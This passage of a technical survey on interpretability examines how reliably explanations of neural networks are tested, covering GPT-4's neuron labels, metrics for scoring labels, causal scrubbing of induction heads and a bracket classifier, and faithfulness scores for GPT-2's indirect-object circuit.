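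OpenAI reported in its announcement of the same title that GPT-4 had labeled all 307,200 neurons and that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activations. OpenAI also warned that a label describes only how a neuron's activity correlates with the text, not how it affects the rest of the network. A neuron that activates on periods might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences. In the paper's contribution notes, Bills and colleagues credit one team member with first noticing that the labels were "overly broad".

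The team also searched for mixtures of neurons that would score higher than single neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that in one layer, the average score rose from 0.147 for single neurons to 0.718 for these mixtures. The search optimized the score, so the improvement is only as meaningful as the score. Researchers have since used the same kind of procedure to label the features of sparse autoencoders.

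### Testing the best labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a random sample of 300 of GPT-4's most successful labels. The sample came from the roughly 1,700 labels, about 0.6% of the total, that had scored at least 0.8.

To measure precision, they asked another language model, GPT-3.5, for 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron activated on it. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each fitted the label. They checked these sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and excluded the wrong or ambiguous ones.

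Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. So about a third of the things a label covered did not activate the neuron, and the label missed half of the things that did. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated in a sentence about a class on Wednesday but did not respond to "Thursday" in another sentence. Labels assigned to neurons at random had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels did contain information, but they were far less accurate than scores above 0.8 suggested.

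Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. This is a strict standard for labels that, according to OpenAI, mainly covered the strongest activations, and a higher threshold might have given better recall. Within the sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's original score, but one would expect a weak relationship because all 300 labels came from the narrow range above 0.8. Still, the result means that someone choosing among the best-scoring labels can't use the score to find the most accurate ones.

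The original score could miss errors because it used just ten pieces of text per neuron, five with top activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. The five top texts all contain "2000", so they fit. The error can come to light only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a fraction p of all texts do, the probability is

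1 − (1 − p)^5 ≈ 5p

For p = 0.1%, this is about 0.5%, so the bad label would get a perfect score more than 99 times in 100. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by deliberately searching for examples of "2001".

They then tested whether the network used the neurons as the labels implied. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into the first prompt should change the answer to "2001". This is activation patching with the exact output predicted in advance. The tasks covered numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, and included unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tense and capital cities.

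For each concept, they patched a growing share of a layer's neurons, starting with those that had the best-scoring labels for it. They compared this with choosing neurons at random and with choosing those that activated most selectively on the relevant words in the test prompts, regardless of their labels.

Using the labels to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. The labels beat random choice only for numbers, and even there they did much worse than choosing by activation.

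The labels may not be the only cause of the failure. The researchers found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so even a perfectly labeled neuron might have failed if the network spreads the concept over hundreds of them. Choosing neurons by activation also had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves. Still, it showed that influential groups of neurons existed. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect.

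Some labels are hard to test because they are ambiguous. GPT-4 labeled one neuron "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language, because its meaning is fixed. That would solve the ambiguity but give up much of the appeal of labels, which is that anyone can read them.

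### Which scores can detect a bad label?

Researchers have scored labels in many other ways, often without giving a reason for their choice. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 metrics in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, using two checks modeled on the randomization test for saliency maps. Each check starts with a neuron that has a good label and a record of which inputs fit that label, then introduces errors into the record.

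The Missing Labels test deletes half of the label's positive entries at random, as if the label were too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds wrong positive entries at random until the number of positive entries doubles, as if the label were too broad. Either change makes the label a worse description of the neuron, so the score should fall. A fall of only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough. A metric passes if its score falls by at least that much for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The researchers ran both tests on real units from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

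Their small example shows how a metric can fail to single out the correct label. A neuron activates on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The correct label is "pet". Recall is 1 for "pet", but it is also 1 for "animal", because all three active pictures show animals. Precision is 1 for "pet", but it is also 1 for "dog", because both dog pictures activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these. It is highest for the correct label, at 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

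The researchers also tested the metrics on units with a known meaning, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, which each stand for one class. They mixed correct and incorrect labels and measured how well each metric ranked the correct ones first, with 1 as a perfect result. The table shows results for ten of the 18 metrics. The two middle columns give the share of real units on which the score fell.

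| Metric | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
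| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

AUC is the chance that an input that activates the neuron fits the label better than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. AUPRC summarizes precision and recall over every possible cutoff. Cosine similarity is like correlation without first subtracting the averages. Only the last five metrics in the table clearly passed.

Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a neuron activates on 100 inputs out of a million, and its label fits exactly those 100. Broadening the label to fit 100 other inputs as well halves its precision and lowers its F1 from 1 to 0.67. But accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and neuron agree, falls only from 100% to 99.99%, because nearly all the inputs neither fit the label nor activate the neuron. This matters especially for sparse autoencoders, whose features are meant to be inactive most of the time.

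Ordinary correlation passes, but the top-and-random version that Bills and colleagues used fails. Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones. If 1% of inputs have wrong entries, there is a 78% chance that the random sample includes none of them, in which case the score can't fall. The same problem arose with "2000" and "2001". Missing these errors would explain how labels that scored above 0.8 could have an average F1 of only 0.56.

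When a language model or an image generator produces new examples of the concept, researchers often compare them with ordinary inputs. They treat the ordinary inputs as negatives even though some contain the concept, so the data is missing labels from the start. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining generated examples with existing text, as Huang and colleagues did, using the generated examples for precision and the existing text for recall.

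Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but the researchers hesitate to recommend it because it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. A metric that fails a test can still be useful: on the units with known meanings, precision failed a test but did almost as well as F1. Those units are unusually easy cases, because training gave each of them a single intended meaning. All 18 metrics compare a label only with what activates the neuron, so none of them would show whether the period neuron helps to capitalize words or to count sentences.

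### When striking examples are evidence

Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024) that researchers should keep looking at examples rather than only report F1 scores. They think mature sciences can rely on single numbers because researchers in those fields already know which hypotheses they are choosing between. Interpretability researchers still disagree about basic matters, such as whether to describe networks in terms of features at all, and they can't get a new hypothesis from a score alone. A physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy would not have considered nuclear reactions, however carefully he measured the Sun's output.

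They also point out that a precise number can still measure the wrong thing. In their own team's work on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, summary statistics made one technique look promising. The researchers didn't discover that the statistics were misleading until they inspected the features. GPT-4's label scores are another example, although in that case better measurements revealed the problem.

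Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. Their main safeguard is what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it must come from the thing under study rather than from noise or the measurement. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century, he didn't need error bars, because the cells were too regular to be noise and too intricate to be a flaw in the lens. The evidence would have been just as strong if he had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens and left them out. Their example from interpretability is the pattern of weights between curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier.

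The argument depends on ruling out other sources of the pattern, which can fail with saliency maps. A map can look richly structured because the photograph is, as the maps of random networks showed. Weights carry less of this risk because examining them doesn't involve an input photograph or sentence.

Like a saliency map, a neuron's top examples can show a clear pattern that doesn't come from what the neuron has learned. Ten questions about the meaning of songs are too similar to be a coincidence, but the similarity may come from what Quora's users ask and from how BERT groups related sentences. A researcher can check the first possibility by repeating the search on different text, and the second by comparing the neuron with random directions. If the pattern appears in every collection of text and random directions don't produce anything like it, the examples are good evidence that the neuron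 responds to something specific. To find out how far the label applies, the researcher also needs examples from the neuron's whole range of activations and examples chosen because they fit the label.

A clear sign of structure shows only that there is something to explain. Olah and Jermyn say people could argue over how to interpret the curve detectors' weights, but not over whether something is there. The same is true of neuron 221. The song questions reflected a real property of BERT, which gives similar sentences similar activations, but "song titles" was the wrong label for that property.

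## Induction heads: an explanation written as a testable hypothesis

A neuron label describes only what activates one neuron. An explanation of a mechanism must also describe how each part of the network uses the output of the others. A well-known example is the explanation of induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue repeated text.

If token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token. For example, one small model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a passage mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the head should make "ley" more likely.

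To do this, the head has to find the right earlier token. Every attention head computes a query from the current token's list of numbers and a key from each earlier token's list. It copies information, called the value, mostly from the tokens whose keys match the query. In the standard account, a "previous-token head" in the first layer adds a record of the preceding token to each token's list, so the list for the first "ley" includes a record of "urs". In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the second "urs", matches it to the record of "urs" in the first "ley"'s key, and copies "ley" to its output.

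Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads in 2021. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its prompt. Part of their evidence was that ablating the heads weakened this ability. But the ablation would have had the same effect if the heads worked by a different mechanism from the one proposed.

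### From explanation to experiment

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) proposed a way to derive the experiment from the explanation. The researcher draws the network as a graph, in which each node is a computation and the arrows show which results it uses. The explanation is a second, simpler graph, and the researcher matches each of its nodes to a node in the network. If the explanation is correct, any part of the network without a match should be irrelevant to the behavior.

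If the explanation is right, many activations are interchangeable. For example, if a node matters only because it tests whether a number is greater than 3, its activation on a 5 should work as well as its activation on an 8. If a node doesn't matter at all, its activation on any input should work. Causal scrubbing goes backward from the output and makes all these replacements at once, drawing them at random from the dataset.

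Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes three numbers and outputs True or False. Under the hypothesis, node A tests whether the first number is greater than 3, node B tests whether the second number is, and node D outputs True if either test succeeds. The third number and node C are irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), which has the correct label True, the exchanges might go like this:

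1. D should output True, so draw another input on which it should do the same, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. A's test succeeds on (8, 0, 4), so draw an input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9), and keep the 4. Take the other two numbers from a random input, since they shouldn't affect A. If that input is (2, 7, 1), compute A on (4, 7, 1).
3. B's test fails on (8, 0, 4), so draw an input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (6, 3, 5), and keep the 3. With the other numbers from (9, 8, 0), compute B on (9, 3, 0).
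4. Compute C on any input, such as (1, 2, 8).
5. Pass the three activations to D and compare its output with the label True.

If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs True, although no part of it has processed (5, 6, 7). If A instead tests whether the first number is greater than 4, both tests fail and the network wrongly outputs False. Over many runs, errors like this lower its performance.

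Setting C to zero or to its average would be simpler, but would test a different claim. The hypothesis is that C carries no relevant information, which doesn't imply that the network would work without C. The average may be an activation that no input produces, and using it removes variation that the network may depend on. A resampled activation is one that the network does produce, and it loses only its connection to the current input.

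The researchers measure performance by the loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. They then compute

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_original)

L_original is the intact network's loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the exchanges, and L_baseline is the loss in a comparison where the hypothesis explains nothing. The score is 100% if the exchanges leave the average loss unchanged and 0% if they raise it to L_baseline, though it can fall outside this range.

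### Testing the standard account

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the group's test on a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no neurons. The researchers identified two induction heads and a previous-token head by looking at which tokens each head attended to. They used web text that ended at tokens after which induction often helps predict what comes next.

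The model's loss on this text was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the induction heads' outputs with the outputs those heads produced on unrelated text. The hypothesis therefore had to account for an increase of 0.053.

Under the standard account, the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the previous-token head, and the value only on the token the head copies. Testing these claims separately recovered 90% of the loss for values, 79% for keys, and 51% for queries. Testing them together recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. When the team asked some researchers behind the 2022 induction-heads paper to guess this figure, their answers were roughly right, so specialists don't seem to have believed the simple account was complete.

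The team then revised the hypothesis several times:

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Allows matches on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves several first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces three of those heads with a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
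| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

First-layer heads often draw on the current token, which changes that token's list in a predictable way before the induction head uses it. The standard account leaves this out. Including the average effect of this change raised the total to 62%. Letting the last three tokens count toward a match raised it to 76%, perhaps because a longer match is better evidence of a repeat. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match.

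Some first-layer heads also draw on earlier copies of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for instance, one head drew on every "Democratic" in the text. All the copies look the same at this stage, so the effect is much the same as if the head drew on the current word alone, but this doesn't show in an average over many texts. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head intact recovered 91%. The researchers then simplified the previous-token head again and tested the more precise claim that three of the other heads act as if they drew only on the current token. This recovered 86%.

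The last revision added a rough rule for irregularities in the previous-token head. In "I've", for example, the head attends from "ve" to "I" and skips the apostrophe. The rule brought the total to 89%, although the researchers call it "clearly somewhat wrong".

The fall from 91% to 86% was progress, because the hypothesis with the lower score explained more. A hypothesis that every part of the network matters would always score 100%, because it permits no exchanges. The researchers used the score to guide their revisions, so a test on another model would be stronger evidence than the 89% score.

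The claim that the head copies the earlier token held up well, but the way it finds that token was more complicated. Later work on larger models suggests the same. *Not induction heads created equal* (2025) found that five induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B generally use the words before a repeated token to choose between the different tokens that followed it earlier. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meanings of whole words. Crosbie and Shutova found further evidence that induction heads matter in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. When they ablated a small number of these heads in two larger models, performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to chance.

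### Balanced brackets and the meaning of 72%

The Redwood team also tested its explanation of a small network that classifies whether a string of brackets is balanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and no bracket closes before it opens. The network has three layers with two heads each, and it classified 99.99% of the random test strings correctly.

In the explanation, two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and that it starts with an opening bracket. A third head reads from right to left and checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. An earlier version left out the check on the starting bracket and still recovered 88%, compared with 93% for the corrected version. Someone who had tested only the earlier version would have had little reason to suspect the omission.

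Chan and colleagues then added claims about where the heads get their information. The score was 88% with the claims about the two counting heads, 84% with the claims about the depth head, and 72% with both. They concluded that the explanation was reasonably accurate but incomplete.

It is hard to say how good 72% is. The baseline here was the loss after shuffling the labels, which was 4.30, while the intact network's loss was 0.0003. A score of 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

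−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573

That is equivalent to a score of 87%, so the scrubbed network did worse than a program that ignores the string. One of the researchers later acknowledged that they should have reported this comparison. But the network is extremely confident, and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Measured by accuracy, the scrubbed network did better, with 82% of strings right compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

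The 72% also can't be compared with the 35% for induction, because the baselines differ. The induction baseline disrupted only two heads and left the rest of the model working. Even the standard account of induction would have scored much closer to 100% if it had been measured against shuffled answers. A few months after publication, a member of the team wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". He thought they were low enough to show that the explanations were incomplete, but that they didn't show whether the explanations were mostly right or too incomplete to be useful.

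### How a false hypothesis can pass

In *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether causal scrubbing can tell correct hypotheses from incorrect ones by applying it to small programs they had written themselves. One program added four digits in a fixed order. They tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The error after scrubbing was zero for the correct order and generally higher for orders that differed more from it.

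They also found false hypotheses that passed. Another program added up a list of numbers, the last of which was always 1 or −1, but its answer was always too high by 2. The false hypothesis was that the last number didn't matter, so scrubbing replaced it at random. In half of the cases the replacement had the same value, and the error stayed at 2. In a quarter, −1 replaced 1, which lowered the answer by 2 and made it correct. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaced −1 and the error rose to 4. The average was

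0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2

This equals the program's original error, so the false hypothesis recovered 100%. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual cases, which would have revealed the problem here because half of the errors had changed. They warn that such cancellation is more likely when a network performs its task badly.

Something similar happened in the bracket network. Adding detail to a hypothesis allows more exchanges, which normally lowers the score. But when the researchers resampled separate pieces of the depth head's input from different strings, the score rose from 77% to 84%. Mixing the strings had diluted misleading signals that a single string would have carried, and the researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

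Chan and colleagues prefer to let an opponent add details to the hypothesis in whatever way changes the score most. An explanation that left out something important would then be likely to fail. They prefer this to requiring every output to stay the same, because the explanation would then also have to account for the network's random errors. They have not worked out how to use an opponent in general, and they don't regard a pass as proof, because a later argument can still overturn the explanation.

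A vague hypothesis can also pass. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a program that tests whether 1/x is less than 1/y, and hypothesized that it tests whether x is greater than y. The hypothesis passed because the only inputs were the numbers from 1 to 9, on which the two tests always agree. It correctly described the program's answers on those inputs, but not how the program reached them. The two tests can disagree on other inputs. For example, if x = 2 and y = −1, x is greater than y, but 1/x is not less than 1/y.

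For the same reason, causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the dataset, such as being a man and being a doctor in the earlier translation example. And if only one text in the dataset has the property that the hypothesis treats as important, there is no other text to exchange it with.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Other kinds of simplified description depend on the dataset too. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer networks on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. They were perfect on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, almost perfect on new arrangements, and right about 75% of the time on strings with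 deeper nesting.

The researchers then simplified the second layer's queries and keys to only four dimensions, as people often do to understand what a head is matching. On familiar arrangements, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified network could have concluded that the original had failed to learn the general rule.

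Another simplification, forcing the head to draw only on the highest-scoring bracket instead of on a mixture of brackets, made the opposite error. The simplified network matched the original well except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps seemed larger when the next character depended on a precise rule, such as matching a bracket, than when several nearby clues suggested it. Friedman and colleagues did not test causal scrubbing, but a scrubbing score also describes only the inputs used to compute it.

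### What became of causal scrubbing

Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after these experiments. Buck Shlegeris, a team member, later wrote in a comment on *Causal Scrubbing* that its core contribution was its negative results. He thought few people had built on the method because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, and because the field does not focus much on checking faithfulness. He also doubts that researchers will ever find very faithful explanations of realistic networks, and would rather judge a method by whether it helps with a practical task. Experiments on two small networks cannot support such a broad conclusion. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on other small networks, and had largely confirmed an explanation of how one of them does modular arithmetic.

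Parts of causal scrubbing have spread more widely. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits it with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. Barez and colleagues list causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check a causal explanation. The other is the interchange intervention, which is part of the theory Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues develop in *Causal Abstraction* (2025). Causal scrubbing makes only exchanges that should leave the behavior unchanged, while an interchange intervention can also test a predicted change. In the three-number network, for example, (5, 0, 7) should give True, but replacing A's activation with one from an input that starts with 1 should change the output to False.

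Other researchers have focused on statistics. *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* provides formal tests for claims about circuits, along with software to run them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends controls, held-out data and a performance measure that still has room to change, even when ablating a single head.

The full standard of causal scrubbing remains hard to meet, even for networks designed to be easy to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models in which most weights are zero, and the circuits it found were not fully faithful by that standard. In early results, even one part of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which replaces activations with their averages, so the researchers used mean ablation instead. They argue that these unnatural averages should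 usually harm a circuit's performance, and so are unlikely to make an explanation look better than it is. But averaging can still hide variation that the network needs, so they also checked that ablating the supposedly important parts destroyed performance. They say this check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

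## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: how far a faithfulness score can be trusted

Redwood Research also tried to explain a behavior of a larger model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, because John is giving the drink.

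The researchers filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference between the two names in each sentence. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. If Mary's logit is higher than John's by d, Mary's probability is e^d times John's. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it was higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

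### Twenty-six attention heads

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, drop any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads in seven groups carry out this procedure.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Add a record of "John" to the token after the first "John" |
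| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record to produce the same repeat signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Induction heads usually help a model continue repeated text, but here the model uses their output to locate a repeated name. The circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 can describe its main parts and refer to the published work, as an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows. This complicates any test of whether an AI agent can rediscover the circuit.

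Wang and colleagues found the heads with a method they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later part of the network, while path patching changes it for one chosen destination and holds the other heads fixed, so it measures the head's direct effect on that destination. The researchers took the replacement activations from the same sentence template with three unrelated names, none repeated. They first looked for heads that affected the output directly, then for heads that affected the name movers' queries, and so on back toward the input.

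They also tested the roles separately. When they passed a name through a name mover's weights, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads might steer the name movers away from the word "John" or from the place where "John" first appears. To separate these two signals, the researchers patched in activations from sentences that reversed one or both of them. Reversing the word signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so that the model now preferred John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary. A simple formula fits these results fairly well:

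logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × word

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. The experiment reversed the answer as the explanation predicts, which is much stronger evidence than showing that the heads matter.

The account leaves out the layers of neurons between the attention layers, which the researchers kept intact while testing the circuit. When they ablated all of these layers except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task on their own.

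### Backup heads

Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, though it should have ruined the model's performance if those heads copy "Mary" to the output. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name, and the negative name movers opposed it less.

Wang and colleagues picked the eight strongest of these replacements and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, and the other four follow different patterns. The researchers suggest that the backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains it to work without them, but they did not test this.

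A small drop in performance after ablating a component doesn't show that the component does nothing, because other components may immediately take over its role.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside circuit C is ablated, and F(M) the average logit difference for the whole model. They ablated a head by replacing its activation with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which name.

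Faithfulness requires the circuit's logit difference, F(C), to be close to the full model's, F(M). The circuit's was 3.10 and the model's was 3.56, a gap of 0.46, so the circuit's faithfulness score was 87%.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both suffer the same damage. For every set of heads K within the circuit,

incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K means C without the heads in K. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms, either of which gives a logit difference of 4 by itself, and a researcher has found only one. The circuit's faithfulness score is 100%. But if the researcher ablates everything in it, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0 while the model's stays at 4, which reveals the missing mechanism.

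Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. The differences were small when K was a random subset or a whole group, such as all the name movers. A search that built K one head at a time to maximize the difference found flaws much better, reaching a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets it found contained heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what was missing from the circuit.

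Minimality requires every head to earn its place. For each head v, there should be some set K for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. For example, the logit difference was 1.01 without three of the S-inhibition heads and 0.24 without all four, so the fourth contributed 0.77, or 22% of the model's 3.56. All 26 heads contributed at least 1%. This is a lenient test, because the researchers could choose a different K for each head, and the contribution of some backup heads was barely above 1%.

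A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. It had only 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. Yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, even though the researchers knew it lacked heads the model uses. Ablating random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete. The harder search found similarly large flaws in both circuits.

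Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating Mary's name as well should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and the model preferred John 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting an extra mention of John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The result supports the idea that the model relies on detecting repeats, but it provides little evidence about which heads detect them.

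### One circuit, many scores

The 87% figure depends on both the circuit and how the researchers measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then measured the indirect-object circuit in several ways.

| Change in method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
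| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every token, ignoring the circuit's claims about where each head matters | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences that name the giver first | Higher |
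| Average the percentages for each sentence instead of the logit differences | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at specific tokens, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues think ablating connections at those tokens best matches the claim, and this gave a median faithfulness score well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does, so it doesn't reproduce the model's behavior. Seeing such scores might have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit or led them to add different connections to it.

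The last row of the table is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 4 and 1.5. The scores for the two sentences are 4/4 = 100% and 1.5/0.5 = 300%, which average 200%. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives

(4 + 1.5) / (4 + 0.5) ≈ 122%

Wang and colleagues averaged across sentences before dividing. The circuit is the same in both calculations. The mean of the percentages is higher because the sentence on which the model barely had a preference counts as much as any other.

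Scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore come from a circuit that is too strong on some sentences and too weak on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a researcher testing a claim about connections should ablate connections. Other choices depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain, as Miller and colleagues showed with a tiny network that runs a known program. At each position in a text, the network outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its activation with the one from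 another text changes nothing, because positions are numbered the same way in every text. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the kind of ablation, even though the program is known.

An earlier study defined the correct circuit for this network by zero ablation but searched for it with three methods based on resampling, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to score connections and also defined the correct circuit by resampling, all three found it perfectly.

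The same issue affects the indirect-object circuit. If the ablated heads' outputs are replaced with averages from sentences of the same form, they still supply the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to determine which name. If the outputs are replaced with zeros, the circuit would also have to include whatever makes the model predict a name. Both are reasonable things to study, but their scores can't be compared.

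### Testing a fixed circuit

Even when the ablation method is clearly stated, a faithfulness score means little without something to compare it with. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all 100. A circuit that was no better than a random set would have a 1 in 101 chance of doing this. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test is easy to pass, because a random set of connections may not even link the input to the output.

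The formal tests in *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* are more demanding. Citing this paper and one other study, Makou and colleagues report that many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. They also describe uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's finding that the indirect-object circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

A researcher can also put a confidence interval around the average score to show how much it might change with another sample of sentences. The interval will shrink as the sample grows, but it applies to only one circuit, one ablation method and one kind of sentence. Even a very narrow interval around 87% would not rule out a score above 100% under a different ablation method, or another circuit that also scores 87%.

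### Circuits that change with the data

Researchers now often find circuits automatically. Attribution patching, a common method, estimates how much the output would change if a connection carried its activation from a different input. It multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, averages the result over many inputs, and keeps the connections with the largest scores. If a task has one circuit, repeating the search on similar data should find mostly the same connections.

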